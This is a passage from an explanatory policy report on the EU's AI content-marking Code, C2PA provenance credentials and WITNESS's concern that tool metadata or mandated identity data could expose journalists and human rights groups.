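WITNESS (2026) had asked for stricter rules in its comments on the March draft. It wanted signatories to be allowed to delete personal information from existing metadata, for instance when the person concerned asks, because a general ban on removing metadata would also preserve names. It also expected other countries to copy the Code, including many without an equivalent of the EU's data protection law.

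WITNESS (2026) criticised the final Code for requiring only a "made by AI" flag and called for a mandatory record of where content came from and what has happened to it. Under its proposal, the record would have to include data about tools, models and the sequence of edits, while data that leads back to people would be protected by default. Tech Policy Press' *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now in Effect* also says the Code's main gap is that this record is optional, but welcomes the Code's provisions on privacy-preserving detection.

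The distinction is useful, but it fails in another of WITNESS's scenarios. A human rights organisation documents war crimes and omits its name from the footage, but the credentials still show which tool signed it. The organisation uses the same tool, under its own name, for its public work in safer regions, so a hostile government can compare the two and conclude who was filming. If 10,000 people around the world use the tool but only one group in the conflict zone does, the tool's name is enough to identify that group.

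Data about tools can thus lead investigators to people, especially when few people use the tool. A longer history gives investigators more to combine, such as times, devices and editing habits, even if each item looks harmless. The bare flag that WITNESS finds inadequate would be safer for this organisation, but the fuller record would be better for a viewer trying to understand an edited video. It is hard to think of a rule that serves both equally well, although letting people at risk leave out the history would help.

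WITNESS also worries that governments could make identity information compulsory, which C2PA's specifications don't prevent. A state could require journalists to register before publishing signed content, without any change to the technology. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025) reviews technical ways of connecting commercial and government identity systems to the standard. WITNESS thinks a well-meaning regulator who doesn't understand these functions is a more likely problem in the near term than a malicious one.

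A government that wants to identify its critics has other means, such as phone records and social media account registration, so a ban on marks in Europe would protect few dissidents elsewhere. But a new registration law is easier to enforce if cameras and editing programs already support signed identities. The EU can reduce this risk by insisting on standards in which software leaves identity out unless the user adds it.

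### Has a mark ever exposed anyone?

WITNESS's scenarios are fictional. Neither Techdirt's article about them nor Nemecek and colleagues' study of the August dispute cites a real case in which someone used an AI mark to identify a person.

This is only mildly reassuring, because text watermarks from Claude and ChatGPT are a few months old, and if a company used individual keys to trace a customer, hardly anyone outside it would know. Even in a court case, the evidence would probably be the account record, and the detector result that led the police to the company might never be mentioned. EFF had to decode printer dots before it could tell people what their printers were recording.
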